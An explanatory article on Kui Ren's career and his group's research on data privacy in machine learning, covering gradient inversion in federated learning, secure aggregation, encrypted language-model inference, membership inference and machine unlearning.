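# Kui Ren's work on privacy and data security in machine learning

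## Who is Kui Ren, and what does his research cover?

Kui Ren (任奎) is a computer scientist in Hangzhou, China, who works on data security, privacy and the security of AI systems. Much of his recent research, nearly all of it with co-authors, deals with data leaks in machine learning. Models learn from data that are often about people, and some of that data can leak while several organisations train a model together, when someone sends the model a question, or later, from the finished model. Ren shares his name with an applied mathematician at Columbia University, so dblp, the standard computer science bibliography, lists him as *Kui Ren 0001*.

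### Career and posts

Ren earned his bachelor's degree at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou in 1998 and his doctorate at Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts in 2007. He then taught at the Illinois Institute of Technology and at the State University of New York at Buffalo, where he was promoted to a named chair. In 2018 he returned to Zhejiang University as a chair professor. He became dean of its College of Computer Science and Technology and of its School of Cyber Science and Technology, which opened in 2019. He also became executive deputy director of the State Key Laboratory of Blockchain and Data Security, a national laboratory at the university.

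In July 2026 Ren became vice president of Hangzhou Dianzi University, an electronics-focused university in the same city as Zhejiang University, according to 新浪科技's *计算机专家任奎任杭州电子科技大学副校长* (2026), a notice from the technology desk of the Chinese portal Sina. Although his title is vice president, he runs the university's entire administration; its previous president left for another university that same month. On 29 July Zhejiang University named a new dean of computer science and relieved Ren of both his deanships, so biographies that still call him dean are out of date. He told the handover meeting that he would stay on as a professor and academic leader in the college, according to 科学网's *尹建伟任浙江大学计算机学院院长* (2026), a notice from the science news site ScienceNet. It is unclear from either notice whether he keeps the laboratory post.

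He also takes part in the Chinese data governance he writes about, as a member of two national committees. One gives expert advice on data policy, and the other works on data standards.

### From stored files to trained models

Ren's best-known early work concerns files that people keep on someone else's servers. In 2010 Cong Wang, Qian Wang, Ren and Wenjing Lou published *Privacy-Preserving Public Auditing for Data Storage Security in Cloud Computing*. The paper addresses the case where a customer has uploaded a large file and deleted the local copy, and an outside auditor needs to check that the cloud company still has all of it without downloading or reading it.

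In their solution, the customer cuts the file into blocks and computes a short cryptographic tag for each one before uploading it. To check the file, the auditor picks some blocks at random, gives each a random weight, and asks the server for the weighted sum of those blocks and a matching combination of their tags. The auditor can test the sum against the combined tag without seeing any single block. Random sampling is enough to catch serious losses. If 1% of the blocks are gone, a check of 460 blocks will include at least one missing block about 99 times in 100.

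Each weighted sum is an equation about the customer's data, so an auditor who collects enough of them can solve for the blocks. To prevent this, the server adds a random mask to each sum before sending it, and the auditor can still verify the masked version.

Machine learning poses much the same problem as this earlier work. Someone needs a model update computed from patient records, but the update can reveal the records, just as a weighted sum of file blocks can reveal the blocks. Ren has also continued to work on the older subject, and his 2025 publications include two journal papers on encrypted databases alongside the work on AI.

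### Where data can leak, in one example

Suppose five hospitals want a model that detects dangerous rhythms in heart traces. No hospital has enough patients to train a good model alone, and they may not share their records with each other.

They could use **federated learning**, in which many data holders train one model together but keep their data and send only model updates to a server. The server sends every hospital the current model. Each hospital runs it on its own patients' heart traces, which never leave the hospital, and computes the **gradient**, a list of numbers for how much to change each model parameter to reduce the error on those patients. The server averages the five gradients, adjusts the model a little, and sends it out again, perhaps for hundreds of rounds.

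The gradient does leave the hospital, though, and it depends on the traces. Suppose a toy model's score for a patient is w·x + b, where x is the patient's list of measurements and w and b are the parameters. For one patient, the gradient for b is a single number e, which reflects how wrong the score was, and the gradient for w is e·x. Anyone who has both can divide the second by the first and recover x exactly, unless e is zero. Real models have many layers, and a hospital normally averages over many patients before it sends anything, so an attacker usually has to search for records that would have produced the gradient. Reconstructing training data from shared gradients or updates is called **gradient inversion**. Researchers still disagree about how well it works under realistic conditions, and Ren's co-authors have taken part in that debate.

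The usual attacker is an **honest-but-curious server**, whose operator follows the protocol but tries to learn private data from what the server receives. One protection is **secure aggregation**, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the participants' updates. In a simple version, every pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If hospital A's update is 4, hospital B's is 7 and their secret is 50, the server receives 54 and −43. Neither number alone reveals a hospital's update, but together they add up to 11, the sum of the two updates.

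The sum can give something away too, especially when few hospitals take part or when one patient is very unusual. **Differential privacy** addresses this by adding noise, and it puts a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a result. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one patient, and let M be the noisy training procedure. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible outcomes,

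Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Here δ is a small allowance for failure, and ε sets the strength of the privacy guarantee. With δ at zero and ε at 0.1, adding or removing one patient can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 10%. With ε at 5, it can multiply that probability by up to about 148, a much weaker guarantee. A smaller ε needs more noise, which generally makes the model less accurate.

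Now the model is finished, and a small clinic wants to use it to read a new patient's trace. If the clinic sends the trace to one of the hospitals, that hospital sees it. If the hospital sends the model to the clinic instead, the hospital loses control of the model. Cryptographers have two main ways to avoid both problems. **Homomorphic encryption** allows computation on data without decrypting it, so the clinic encrypts the trace, the hospital runs the model on the encrypted numbers, and only the clinic can decrypt the answer. **Secure two-party computation** lets two parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. The clinic might split a measurement of 12 into two random-looking shares, 3,005 and −2,993, and give the hospital one of them. Each side can add its own shares alone, but to multiply or compare values, the two sides must exchange masked numbers.

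A neural network needs an enormous number of such operations, so both methods require a lot of computation. In *Privacy-preserving AI can protect your heart data, the bill is the problem*, Zorz (2026) put the overhead of encryption at up to 1,200%.

Even if all of this works perfectly, the finished model can reveal facts about the patients whose records trained it. The simplest attack is **membership inference**, which tests whether a given item was in a model's training data. It often works because models tend to be more confident on records they were trained on. If the hospitals trained the model only on people with heart failure, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was in the training set also learns the neighbour's diagnosis. Other attackers use the model's answers to reconstruct typical features of the training data (model inversion) or to build a working copy of the model (model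 extraction).

Encrypting queries does not help against this attack, because the attacker needs only the correct answers that every user receives. Secure aggregation does not help either, since it hides the individual updates but leaves the final model unchanged. Differential privacy applied during training also protects the finished model, which is one reason researchers accept the lower accuracy it causes.

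If a patient withdraws consent, the hospital can erase the record, but the trained model's parameters still reflect it. The hospitals could retrain the model from scratch without that patient's data, but they would have to do this for every such request. **Machine unlearning** is the attempt to change a trained model, without fully retraining it, so that it behaves as if certain data had never been used.

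### The 2021 survey

Ren, Meng and colleagues (2021) had already covered most of these attacks in *Survey of artificial intelligence data security and privacy protection*, published that February in the Chinese Journal of Network and Information Security. The survey groups known leaks by where the attacker gets the information. Some leaks come through a model's outputs, as in model extraction, model inversion and membership inference. Others come through model updates, when an attacker steals private data during distributed training. In the hospital example, a stranger querying the finished model belongs to the output group and the curious server to the update group.

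The survey groups defences into three kinds. Model structure defences change the model so that it leaks less information, for instance by making it depend less on any single record. Information confusion defences make what an attacker can observe less precise, as when a hospital adds noise to its updates or rounds the model's confidence scores. With query control, the operator monitors how people use the model and blocks anyone whose queries look like an attack.

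The survey is a useful early overview of the field, published almost two years before ChatGPT came out. It collects other researchers' attacks and defences, so it shows more about how Ren's group saw the field than about what the group had found. The new patient's trace, which the clinic wants to keep from the hospital, fits neither group of leaks, although private querying later became one of the most active areas of his co-authors' work. The three kinds of defence do not include removing data from a model. The survey treats the whole subject as a matter of attack and defence, whereas a 2025 paper by Ren and ten co-authors takes data protection to mean control over how data and models are used.

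### Standing, and who did the work

Ren became a fellow of the engineering society IEEE in 2016, the Association for Computing Machinery in 2021, the China Computer Federation in 2022 and the American Association for the Advancement of Science in 2024. In July 2026, Sina's 新浪科技 credited him with more than 500 papers, over 61,000 citations on Google Scholar and an h-index of 111, meaning that 111 of his papers have at least 111 citations each. An older speaker biography, Black Hat's *Kui Ren*, lists 49,000 citations and an h-index of 94 for him.

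Ren's conference papers are a better guide to his current work. By a count of dblp entries, he was an author on fifteen papers at the four leading computer security conferences in 2025: seven at USENIX Security, six at NDSS, and one each at IEEE S&P and CCS. Five of the seven USENIX Security papers are about machine learning: three deal with data leaking from models or gradients, one with sabotage of federated learning, and one with safety failures in language models that take computational shortcuts. The other two cover a general cryptographic method for comparing secret numbers and blockchain payments. His other papers that year include work on voice cloning, Android malware and the internal networks of cars.

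These figures are evidence that other specialists read the work and that reviewers at selective conferences accept it, but not that anyone has repeated an experiment or that an attack works outside its test conditions. The citation totals also combine all his subjects, and the cloud papers have had much longer to collect citations than those on language models. The IEEE fellowship came two years before his return to Zhejiang, so it can hardly be a judgement of his recent AI work. The main claim that his work is used in practice comes from Ren's own research centre. Its team profile, 浙江大学网络空间安全研究中心's *网络空间安全研究中心团队情况介绍表*, describes his results as widely used in industry and lists Huawei, Alibaba, Ant Group and Amazon among the funders of his projects.

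dblp lists 36 journal articles and 35 conference papers for Ren in 2025, about one every five days, and he is the first author of none of them. In most of computer science, the first author did the largest share of the work and is often a doctoral student, while senior researchers who supervised the project or ran the group are listed at the end. Cryptographers often list names alphabetically, in which case the order doesn't show who did what. Ren is second to last on all seven of the USENIX Security papers. Chun Chen is listed last on six of them. He was director of the State Key Laboratory when Ren was his deputy, according to a July 2024 notice from 杭州高新区(滨江)区块链与数据安全研究院 (2024), a Hangzhou institute that works with the laboratory.

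An author list doesn't show whether a senior author contributed a paper's central idea or funding and advice. Several of Ren's regular co-authors also lead their own research. According to the profile from 浙江大学网络空间安全研究中心, Zhan Qin, a co-author of the 2021 survey, works on AI security and data privacy. Zhibo Wang, a co-author of the gradient leakage paper, has his own national grants in the same area. Bingsheng Zhang specialises in secure computation between several parties and has written a book on privacy-preserving machine learning, so he probably contributed at least as much as Ren to the paper on comparing secret numbers.

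## Can private data train or query a model without being exposed?

In the hospital example, private data leave their owner when a hospital sends the server an update and when the clinic sends a hospital a patient's trace. Ren's co-authors have worked on both steps. Cryptography can protect either one against an operator who follows the protocol, but it makes the computation far slower. Researchers also disagree about how dangerous it is to send updates without cryptographic protection.

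### How a server can rebuild data from an update

With a real network, unlike the toy model, the server has to search for the patient's record. It starts with a guess, such as an image of random pixels, and computes the gradient that the current model produces on that guess. It then compares this gradient with the hospital's, adjusts the pixels slightly to bring the two closer, and repeats this thousands of times. If the gradients end up nearly identical, the guess often looks like the original image. In symbols, the server looks for

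x* = argmin over x′ of Dist(∇ℓ(x′, y), g) + α·R(x′).

Here g is the hospital's gradient, ∇ℓ(x′, y) is the gradient for the guess x′ with label y, and Dist measures how far apart they are. R penalises guesses that do not look like real data, such as images whose neighbouring pixels differ wildly, and α sets that penalty's weight. The server can often work out the labels beforehand from the gradient of the last layer.

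The search is easiest when the hospital computes a single gradient on all its data. Usually, a hospital trains for a while before it sends anything. If it has N samples, processes them in batches of B and goes through the whole set E times (E epochs), it makes U = EN/B local updates. With 500 samples, batches of 50 and 5 epochs, that is 50 updates. The server has only the models from before and after this training, and the difference between them is roughly the sum of 50 gradients. All but the first were computed on intermediate models that the server never receives. An attacker who treats the sum as one gradient therefore has 49 others mixed in, and the error grows with every update.

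### The case that the threat is limited

Du, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, tested how well these attacks work outside favourable laboratory conditions. "SoK" stands for systematisation of knowledge, a type of survey in security research, and Ren is one of the seven authors. They began by ranking what earlier attacks had assumed:

- Level 0: the attacker has the gradient, the model, the dimensions of the data and the number of samples.
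- Level 1: the attacker also uses general knowledge, such as the smoothness of natural images.
- Level 2: the attacker knows the statistical distribution of the client's data.
- Level 3: the attacker knows the client's training settings, such as batch size and learning rate.
- Level 4: the attacker has batch normalisation statistics, which are averages and variances that the network computes from the client's batch.
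- Level 5: the server tampers with the model or the protocol.

Du and colleagues consider only Levels 0 and 1 easy to obtain in practice. They regard Level 5 as unrealistic because clients could notice the tampering. Their experiments assume an honest-but-curious server and mostly use images.

The researchers first varied the training setup. They scored reconstructions with LPIPS, which compares the features a neural network extracts from two images. Zero means identical, and they treated anything above 0.1 as unrecognisable. On batches of four tiny photographs, a standard attack's reconstructions scored 0.019 after one local update, 0.123 after two and 0.252 after eight. When the client split its data into several batches, knowing the batch size barely helped the attacker. The attacks worked well only for images smaller than 64 × 64 pixels in batches of fewer than 30. Even reconstructions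 that preserved outlines often lost details. In one, for example, a clock showed no readable time.

Next they attacked nine networks throughout 100 rounds of training and found that reconstruction worked only in the early rounds. Removing even one skip connection, a shortcut that carries information past some layers in many modern networks, could also make the attack fail.

The last experiments tested changes that clients make to gradients before sending them, often just to save bandwidth. In one test, rounding the gradient values to 2 bits (quantization) stopped the attacks and lowered accuracy by at most 5%. This is a strong result because the victim had only ten images and made a single update, which favours the attacker. Clipping large values did almost nothing to stop the attacks. The paper concluded that gradient inversion is "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible".

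The evidence that the attacks are "constrained" is better than the evidence that they are "easily defensible". Du and colleagues counted a defence as acceptable if it lowered accuracy by up to 30%, which few hospitals would tolerate. They also rely mostly on averages. In batches of 20, one attack exposed only 4% of the images by their stricter test, but it exposed the most vulnerable image 47.5% of the time. With batches of 100, another attack still exposed the most vulnerable image about 9% of the time. They think these figures support using averages, but the worst case seems more relevant to a hospital, which has to protect every patient.

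### FEDLEAK and the dispute over realistic conditions

At the same conference, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* that an honest-but-curious server can reconstruct data in realistic settings. They argue that earlier attacks failed because the search was poor, even though the gradient contained enough information. For example, a small network for handwritten digits has 4.9 million parameters, while a batch of 64 digits has about 50,000 pixels, so the gradient provides about 97 equations for every unknown pixel.

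Their attack, FEDLEAK, changes the search in two ways. It matches only the half of the gradient values with the largest magnitude, since small values mostly add noise. It also computes the direction of each step at two nearby points and blends the results to make overshooting less likely. Du and colleagues had seen a similar benefit from matching only part of the gradient. They got a better image by matching the gradient of a single block, which held 2.27% of a network's parameters, than by matching the whole gradient.

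Fan and colleagues mainly report PSNR, a measure of pixel error in decibels where higher is better. The typical error is a tenth of the full brightness range at 20 dB and almost a third at 10 dB. On batches of 16 small photographs, FEDLEAK reached 23.1 dB, while three older attacks reached at most 11.3 dB. On microscope images of lung and colon tissue, it reached 18.4 dB after one local update and 13.6 dB after twelve. Three volunteers judged whether the reconstructed tissue images showed the same content as the originals. They found a strong match for 20.4% of FEDLEAK's reconstructions and 0.35% of those from an earlier attack.

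| | Du and colleagues | Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 1 to 100; attacks struggle from about 30 | 16 to 64; quality falls slowly |
| Local updates | Up to 10; most reconstructions fail after a few | Up to 12; some images remain recognisable |
| Models | Mainly convolutional networks, plus one transformer | Mainly convolutional networks, plus one transformer |
| Training stage | Attack works only in early rounds | Attack works up to round 10,000 |
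| Quantization | 2 bits stops attacks at little cost in accuracy | Stops the attack, but accuracy falls to about 10% |

Some of this disagreement is about what counts as a leak. FEDLEAK's tissue images had an average LPIPS of 0.345, more than three times the level at which Du and colleagues call an image unrecognisable, but the volunteers recognised a fifth of them. The quantization results do not contradict each other, because Fan and colleagues used different data and tested 32, 16, 8, 4 and 1 bits, but not the 2 bits that had worked so well.

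The two papers do conflict on how the stage of training affects an attack's success. Du and colleagues tested this with an attack from 2020, which failed late in training, but a better attack could still succeed then. Fan and colleagues saw little change in FEDLEAK's success after the first several rounds.

A newer attack supports Fan and colleagues on this point but raises doubts about FEDLEAK itself. In *Cracking Federated Privacy* (2026), Zhu, Yang and colleagues split the search in two, matching first the gradient's direction and then its size. They reached 47.7 dB for a single small photograph, against 25.5 dB for the best earlier attack, and recovered facial details even from a fully trained model. But with batches of 16 or more they did no better than older methods, and extra local updates weakened the attack. They conclude that the risk is greatest in settings such as phones that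 train on little data per round.

Zhu and colleagues also reran FEDLEAK. In their usual test framework it reached only 14.0 dB on a single small photograph, though adapting the code to that framework may have hurt its performance. It did much better in its own released setup, which replaces the common ReLU activation function with Sigmoid and computes gradients with the network in training mode. Both choices can affect how much a gradient reveals. The released code also searches through an image generator, although the FEDLEAK paper describes adjusting the pixels directly. If the published results came from the released setup, they may not carry over to ordinary networks.

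There is no consensus yet. *SoK: Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025), a second survey at the 2025 conference, ranks gradient inversion among the most critical threats to federated learning. On present evidence, a hospital that sends a gradient computed on one patient is taking a serious risk. The published attacks probably pose little risk to a hospital that makes 50 updates on 500 patients, but a future attack might succeed. Almost all of these experiments used images, so they provide little evidence about heart traces or text.

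### What secure aggregation adds

With secure aggregation, the server has to recover all the participants' data at once. FEDLEAK became much weaker when Fan and colleagues combined the updates of two clients, and it failed with three, so secure aggregation would protect the five hospitals well against it. But it added about 700 seconds per client and 790 seconds on the server to each round, while the training itself took a client 2.6 seconds.

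Noise can also help. Differential privacy, combined with another defence, stopped the FEDLEAK attack completely only when ε was 100 or lower. An ε of 100 gives practically no formal guarantee, so stopping this attack takes much less noise than meaningful formal protection would require.

Secure aggregation is much less safe if the server is malicious. *Breaking Secure Aggregation* (Wang, Chang et al., 2024), which Ren co-authored, showed how such a server can recover every client's labels from the sum alone. In the hospital example, the labels would be diagnoses.

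The server sends each client a slightly different model, in which it has altered one batch normalisation layer. The alteration fixes the numbers that enter the model's last layer, whatever the patient data are, so the server knows them in advance. These numbers multiply each client's contribution to the gradient. Suppose hospital A's hidden value is 4 and hospital B's is 7. The server sets A's multipliers to 1 and 1, and B's to 1 and 2. It then receives two sums, 4 + 7 = 11 and 4 + 14 = 18, and subtracts the first from the second to get B's value, 7.

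Once the server has separated the values, it can count the labels. For each class, the gradient of the last layer's bias equals the probability p that the model gives to that class minus the share of the batch with that label. The server has also fixed p, so it can calculate the share from the gradient. If the class is a diagnosis, p is 0.2 and the gradient is −0.3, then half of the batch has that diagnosis.

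Wang and colleagues report 100% accuracy on several datasets and models. They assume that each client makes only one local update, and the attack recovers label counts, not records. They call it stealthy because it changes a single layer. The 2025 survey, which shares several authors with this paper, puts the same attack at Level 5 and dismisses that level as too easy to detect. How easy the attack is to detect depends on whether clients check the models they receive. Clients could expose it by comparing their models, since the server has to send each of them a different one.

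### Asking a language model an encrypted question

Someone who sends a confidential document to a language model on a company's servers faces the clinic's problem of getting an answer without revealing the question. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *BumbleBee*, built a system for this using secure two-party computation, in which one party holds the model and the other holds the input. Most of the authors work at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, but Ren does not.

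Transformers, the type of network behind language models, take a lot of resources to run this way because they multiply very large matrices hundreds of times per query. Even looking up a word becomes a multiplication with the table for the entire vocabulary, because the server must not learn which word it is. Transformers also apply complicated functions to millions of values. A single run of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, needs about 3.9 million evaluations of one such function.

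To multiply two numbers that are split into shares, x₀ + x₁ and y₀ + y₁, the parties need the products x₀y₁ and x₁y₀, each of which combines one party's share with the other's. BumbleBee computes these products with homomorphic encryption. In earlier systems, the encrypted results were long lists in which only a few entries mattered. BumbleBee blanks out the useless entries and merges many lists into one before sending the result, which reduces communication for this step by 80% to 90%.

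BumbleBee approximates the complicated functions, which are almost straight except near zero, with one or two simple polynomials in the middle and straight lines on either side. The pieces nearly agree where they meet, so the system can save resources by using a slightly inaccurate test to decide which one applies.

With these changes, running BERT-base, a small model that classifies text, on an input of 128 tokens (words or parts of words) took 6.4 GB of communication, about 90% less than an earlier system called BOLT. Lu and colleagues also ran LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, which generated one token in about 8 minutes on ordinary processors. At that rate, an answer of 100 tokens would take more than 13 hours. BumbleBee showed that private inference on a model of this size is possible, but it is far too slow for a chatbot.

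BumbleBee also requires both parties to stay online and exchange messages throughout. Zhang, Liu and colleagues, again including Ren, removed this requirement with NEXUS, a system described in *Secure Transformer Inference Made Non-interactive* at the same 2025 conference. The client sends one encrypted input, the server computes on it using homomorphic encryption, and the client receives one encrypted result. According to the NEXUS presentation, this takes 53.6 times less communication than BumbleBee, and graphics processors make it 42.3 times faster.

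As *MOAI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out, the NEXUS team calculated those speeds by adding up the times for individual operations, without running a whole model from start to finish. The total also left out the time needed to convert encrypted data between the formats that different operations need. Zhicong Huang of Ant Group co-wrote both *MOAI* and BumbleBee, but *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026), which comes from outside his group, makes the same objection. NEXUS's communication savings are therefore more convincing than its reported speeds.

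Later systems have fixed some of these problems. According to *MOAI*, the THOR system ran a complete transformer without interaction in 2025, and the 2026 implementation does so for Llama 3 8B, a more capable model than LLaMA-7B. Among interactive systems, *Breaking the Layer Barrier* (2025) reports half of BumbleBee's communication and, with graphics processors, 1.8 times less delay. *Euston* (Gao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the user's side of non-interactive systems, which still involves large encrypted files and heavy computation. Other researchers save work by encrypting only the private part of a prompt. The main obstacle is still the amount of computation that homomorphic encryption requires.

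BumbleBee also assumes that both parties follow the protocol, so it does not guarantee a correct answer if the hospital cheats. Cheng, Xia and colleagues (2025) built a system that protects against cheating, and they report speeds comparable to BumbleBee's once a query begins. Neither system limits what the answers reveal, so a user could still copy the model or attempt membership inference. Encryption may make such attacks harder to stop, because the hospital cannot read the queries to look for suspicious ones.

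## What can a trained model reveal about its data, and can the data be removed?

The model's answers can show whose records the hospitals used for training, even when encryption hides the clinic's question. Ren's co-authors measured this leak in language models and in models that answer questions about images. They also tested whether an operator can remove data after training, and found that current methods for language models leave clear traces.

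### How membership inference works

Models tend to be more confident on their training data because some of the adjustments made during training fit only those examples and don't help with similar data.

For language models, the usual measure of this is **perplexity**. The model goes through a text and gives a probability pᵢ to each token that actually comes next. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log pᵢ).

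A text's perplexity is 4 if the model gives every token a probability of 1/4, and 20 if it gives every token 1/20. A simple membership test is to guess that a text was in the training data if its perplexity is below a threshold.

The average accuracy of such a test can be misleading. Suppose an attacker tries two tests on 1,000 patients whose records were in the training data (members) and 1,000 whose records were not (non-members):

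| | Members flagged (true positive rate) | Non-members flagged (false positive rate) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 600 (60%) | 400 (40%) | 60% |
| Test B | 100 (10%) | 1 (0.1%) | 55% |

Test A is more accurate, but 40% of the patients it flags are not members. Test B misses most members, but 99% of the patients it flags are members, so it exposes 100 patients with near certainty. The difference matters more when members are rare. If only 100 of 10,000 people were members, test A would flag 60 members and 3,960 non-members, while test B would flag 10 members and about 10 non-members.

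Researchers therefore often report two numbers. One is the AUC, the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The other is the true positive rate at a fixed low false positive rate, often 1%, where guessing would also give 1%.

### Language models that return only text

Large language models are difficult targets because they typically train on each text only a few times, among a huge number of others. Many companies also return only the generated text, not its probabilities. In *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) showed that an attacker can estimate these probabilities from the text alone.

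Their attack, PETAL, gives the model the beginning of a text and looks only at the first token it generates. Suppose the real text continues with "physician" and the model writes "doctor". The words are close in meaning, so the model probably gave "physician" a fairly high probability too. PETAL measures this similarity and converts it into an estimated log probability with a straight-line formula. It repeats this for every token to estimate the text's perplexity. To fit the line, the attacker needs a model with visible probabilities, and He and colleagues used GPT-2 XL, an open model from 2019. The slope of the line was similar for all four models they compared.

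They used two benchmarks. WikiMIA has Wikipedia texts about events, and MIMIR has seven kinds of text from the Pile, a public collection of training data. These are the results for Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, with the true positive rate at 1% false positives in brackets:

| Test | WikiMIA | MIMIR average |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity from real probabilities | 0.64 (6.2%) | 0.70 (16.9%) |
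| PETAL, text only | 0.64 (4.9%) | 0.67 (14.4%) |
| Best earlier text-only test | 0.51 (1.0%) | 0.55 (6.2%) |

The earlier text-only tests, which changed some words in the prompt and measured how much the output changed, barely worked. PETAL does almost as well as a test with access to the real probabilities, so hiding the probabilities gives little protection. But neither test is very good. PETAL's average on MIMIR is raised by its high scores on computer code (0.87) and maths problems (0.85). It averages 0.59 on the other five kinds of text, including only 0.54 on ordinary web pages.

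Fine-tuned models, which a developer has trained further on a smaller specialised dataset, leak much more. On a Llama model that another developer had fine-tuned on medical conversations, PETAL reached an AUC of 0.87 and found 20.7% of members at a 1% false positive rate. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) also concludes that these attacks work much better on fine-tuned models than on pre-trained ones. A hospital would probably fine-tune an existing model, so this result is more relevant to hospitals than the weak results on web pages.

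### Testing sets of images

In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Vision-Language Models*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, two open models that answer questions about images. They targeted the data used for instruction tuning, a late training stage that uses selected images with questions and correct answers. A hospital's X-rays and reports would probably enter a model at this stage.

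They first asked LLaVA a question from the dataset and measured how close its reply came to the dataset's answer. On single examples, this gave an AUC of only 0.57. They then made two changes. They tested sets of examples that were either all members or all non-members, so that small differences could add up, and they varied the **temperature**, a setting that many services let users change. A model gives each possible next token j a score zⱼ, and the temperature T controls how the scores become probabilities:

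pⱼ = exp(zⱼ/T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ/T).

A higher temperature evens out the probabilities. The correct token often has a large lead on training data, so its lead can shrink more. In the paper's illustration, raising the temperature cuts the correct token's lead in probability over the other tokens from 0.93 to 0.17 for a member of the training data, but only from 0.29 to 0.13 for a non-member.

Hu and colleagues built four attacks, which need different kinds of access:

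- **Shadow model:** The attacker has similar data, trains a copy of the model, and learns from it how replies to members and non-members change with temperature. Against LLaVA, this was over 80% accurate with sets of 5 and about 90% accurate with sets of 10.
- **Reference set:** The attacker has some known non-members and checks whether the model's replies are significantly better on the target set. With sets of 20 reasoning questions, the AUC was 0.93.
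- **Target set only:** The attacker compares replies to the same questions at a low and a high temperature. With sets of 20 reasoning questions, the AUC was 0.79.
- **Images only:** The attacker does not have the correct answers, so they ask for ten descriptions of each image and measure how similar these are. Descriptions of training images tend to vary less.

The second and third attacks were much weaker when the questions asked for detailed image descriptions, with AUCs of about 0.7 and 0.65. MiniGPT-4 also leaked less than LLaVA, probably because its training adjusts far fewer parameters. The shadow attack needed sets of 40 to reach 88.5% accuracy on MiniGPT-4.

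The attack needs a set of images, which is a realistic requirement because a patient who has regular scans could easily have ten. Hu and colleagues suggest that operators could fix the temperature. This would block the attack that compares two temperatures, but the reference and image-only attacks need only one temperature.

### Do the tests detect membership, or only dates?

A high score means little if members and non-members differ in some other way. In WikiMIA, the members are texts about older events and the non-members are texts about events after the model's training. A test could separate them by detecting recent names alone, and would then wrongly flag an old text that the model never trained on. *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models* (2024), by a different group, has a similar weakness. Its non-member images came from an image generator or from recent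 Flickr pages, so a detector of AI-generated pictures might have done well on some of them.

He and colleagues acknowledge this objection to WikiMIA but argue that telling training texts from later ones is useful in practice. They also used a date split for GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5, where PETAL reached AUCs of 0.67 and 0.61. Those results therefore do not establish that the attack detects membership in commercial models.

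MIMIR avoids the date problem because its members and non-members come from the training and test parts of the same collection. Hu and colleagues point out that an earlier systematic study found that attacks on language models barely beat guessing in most settings, yet He and colleagues report an average of 0.70 for a simple perplexity test on MIMIR. The difference may arise because some versions of MIMIR use non-members chosen to share few phrases with the training data, which makes the task easier.

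The objection largely does not apply to Hu and colleagues' experiments, because they trained the target models themselves and divided the data at random. But they suggest that a real attacker could use data published after the model's release as the reference set, which would reintroduce the date problem.

Other researchers have tried to get around these problems. Tong, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, attack the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Researchers can train a tokenizer from scratch, so they know exactly which data went into it. *Single-Sample Black-Box Membership Inference Attack against Vision-Language Models via Cross-modal Semantic Alignment* (2026) returns to testing single examples.

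*Have You Ever Seen Them?* (Zhu and Yang, 2026), also from Zhejiang University, tests whether the training data contained information about a particular person, in any text. The model is given a few clues about the person, using prompts based on police interview techniques, and a classifier compares the replies. The AUC was up to 0.97 for people and lower for organisations. This test may be closer to what people worry about, since details about one person are often scattered over many texts.

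### Retraining without stopping the service

The cleanest way to delete a patient's record from a model is to retrain the model from scratch without it. To delete records with less computation, an operator can split the training data into parts called shards, train a separate model on each, and combine the models' outputs by vote. Deleting a record then requires retraining only the model whose shard contained it.

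Even so, retraining takes time. If the service stops for every deletion request, users have to wait, and someone could keep it offline by sending requests one after another. If it keeps running on the old models, an attacker can still run membership tests on a record whose owner has asked for its deletion. In *ERASER*, Hu, Lou and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to postpone retraining safely.

ERASER answers a question immediately only if the pending deletions cannot change the result. Suppose 20 models vote 13 to 7 that a heart trace is dangerous. If the pending deletions affect two of the 13, the worst possible result after retraining is 11 to 9, so the answer would stay the same. If they affect four of the 13, it could become 9 to 11, and ERASER has to hold the answer back. In general, the answer is safe if, for every other possible answer b,

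2γ₁ + γ₃ ≤ Γ_b.

Here γ₁ is the number of affected models that voted for the winner, and γ₃ is the number that voted for neither the winner nor b. Γ_b is the winner's lead over b, minus one if b would win a tie. A vote that moves from the winner to b reduces the lead by two, so γ₁ counts double.

ERASER reduced waiting time by up to 99% and computation by up to 31% compared with a service that ignores waiting users when it handles deletions. However, a record marked for deletion stays in the model until the next retraining, so ERASER protects it only from people who see only the final answers. ERASER also works only for models that choose from a fixed list of answers. Training dozens of large language models and having them vote on every sentence would take far too much computation.

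### What remains after unlearning

Developers of language models therefore mostly rely on approximate unlearning. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses a training step. If θ stands for the parameters, ℓ(x) for the error on text x and η for the step size, then

training: θ ← θ − η∇ℓ(x); unlearning: θ ← θ + η∇ℓ(x).

After a few such steps, the model does worse on x, but that alone does not show that every trace of x is gone.

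In *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual audits of unlearning are too easy to pass. An auditor typically has the model unlearn some randomly chosen texts, then checks whether a membership test can tell them from texts the model never trained on. But a good model handles many new texts as well as its training texts, so the test may be unable to tell them apart even before unlearning.

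They solve this by adding texts with wrong labels to the training data, such as "I love this movie so much!" labelled as negative. A model is unlikely to give that label unless it trained on the example, so any trace is much easier to detect. For each text, the auditor then trains one group of comparison models on the text and makes them unlearn it, and trains a second group without it. The auditor checks which group's output the audited model's output resembles more.

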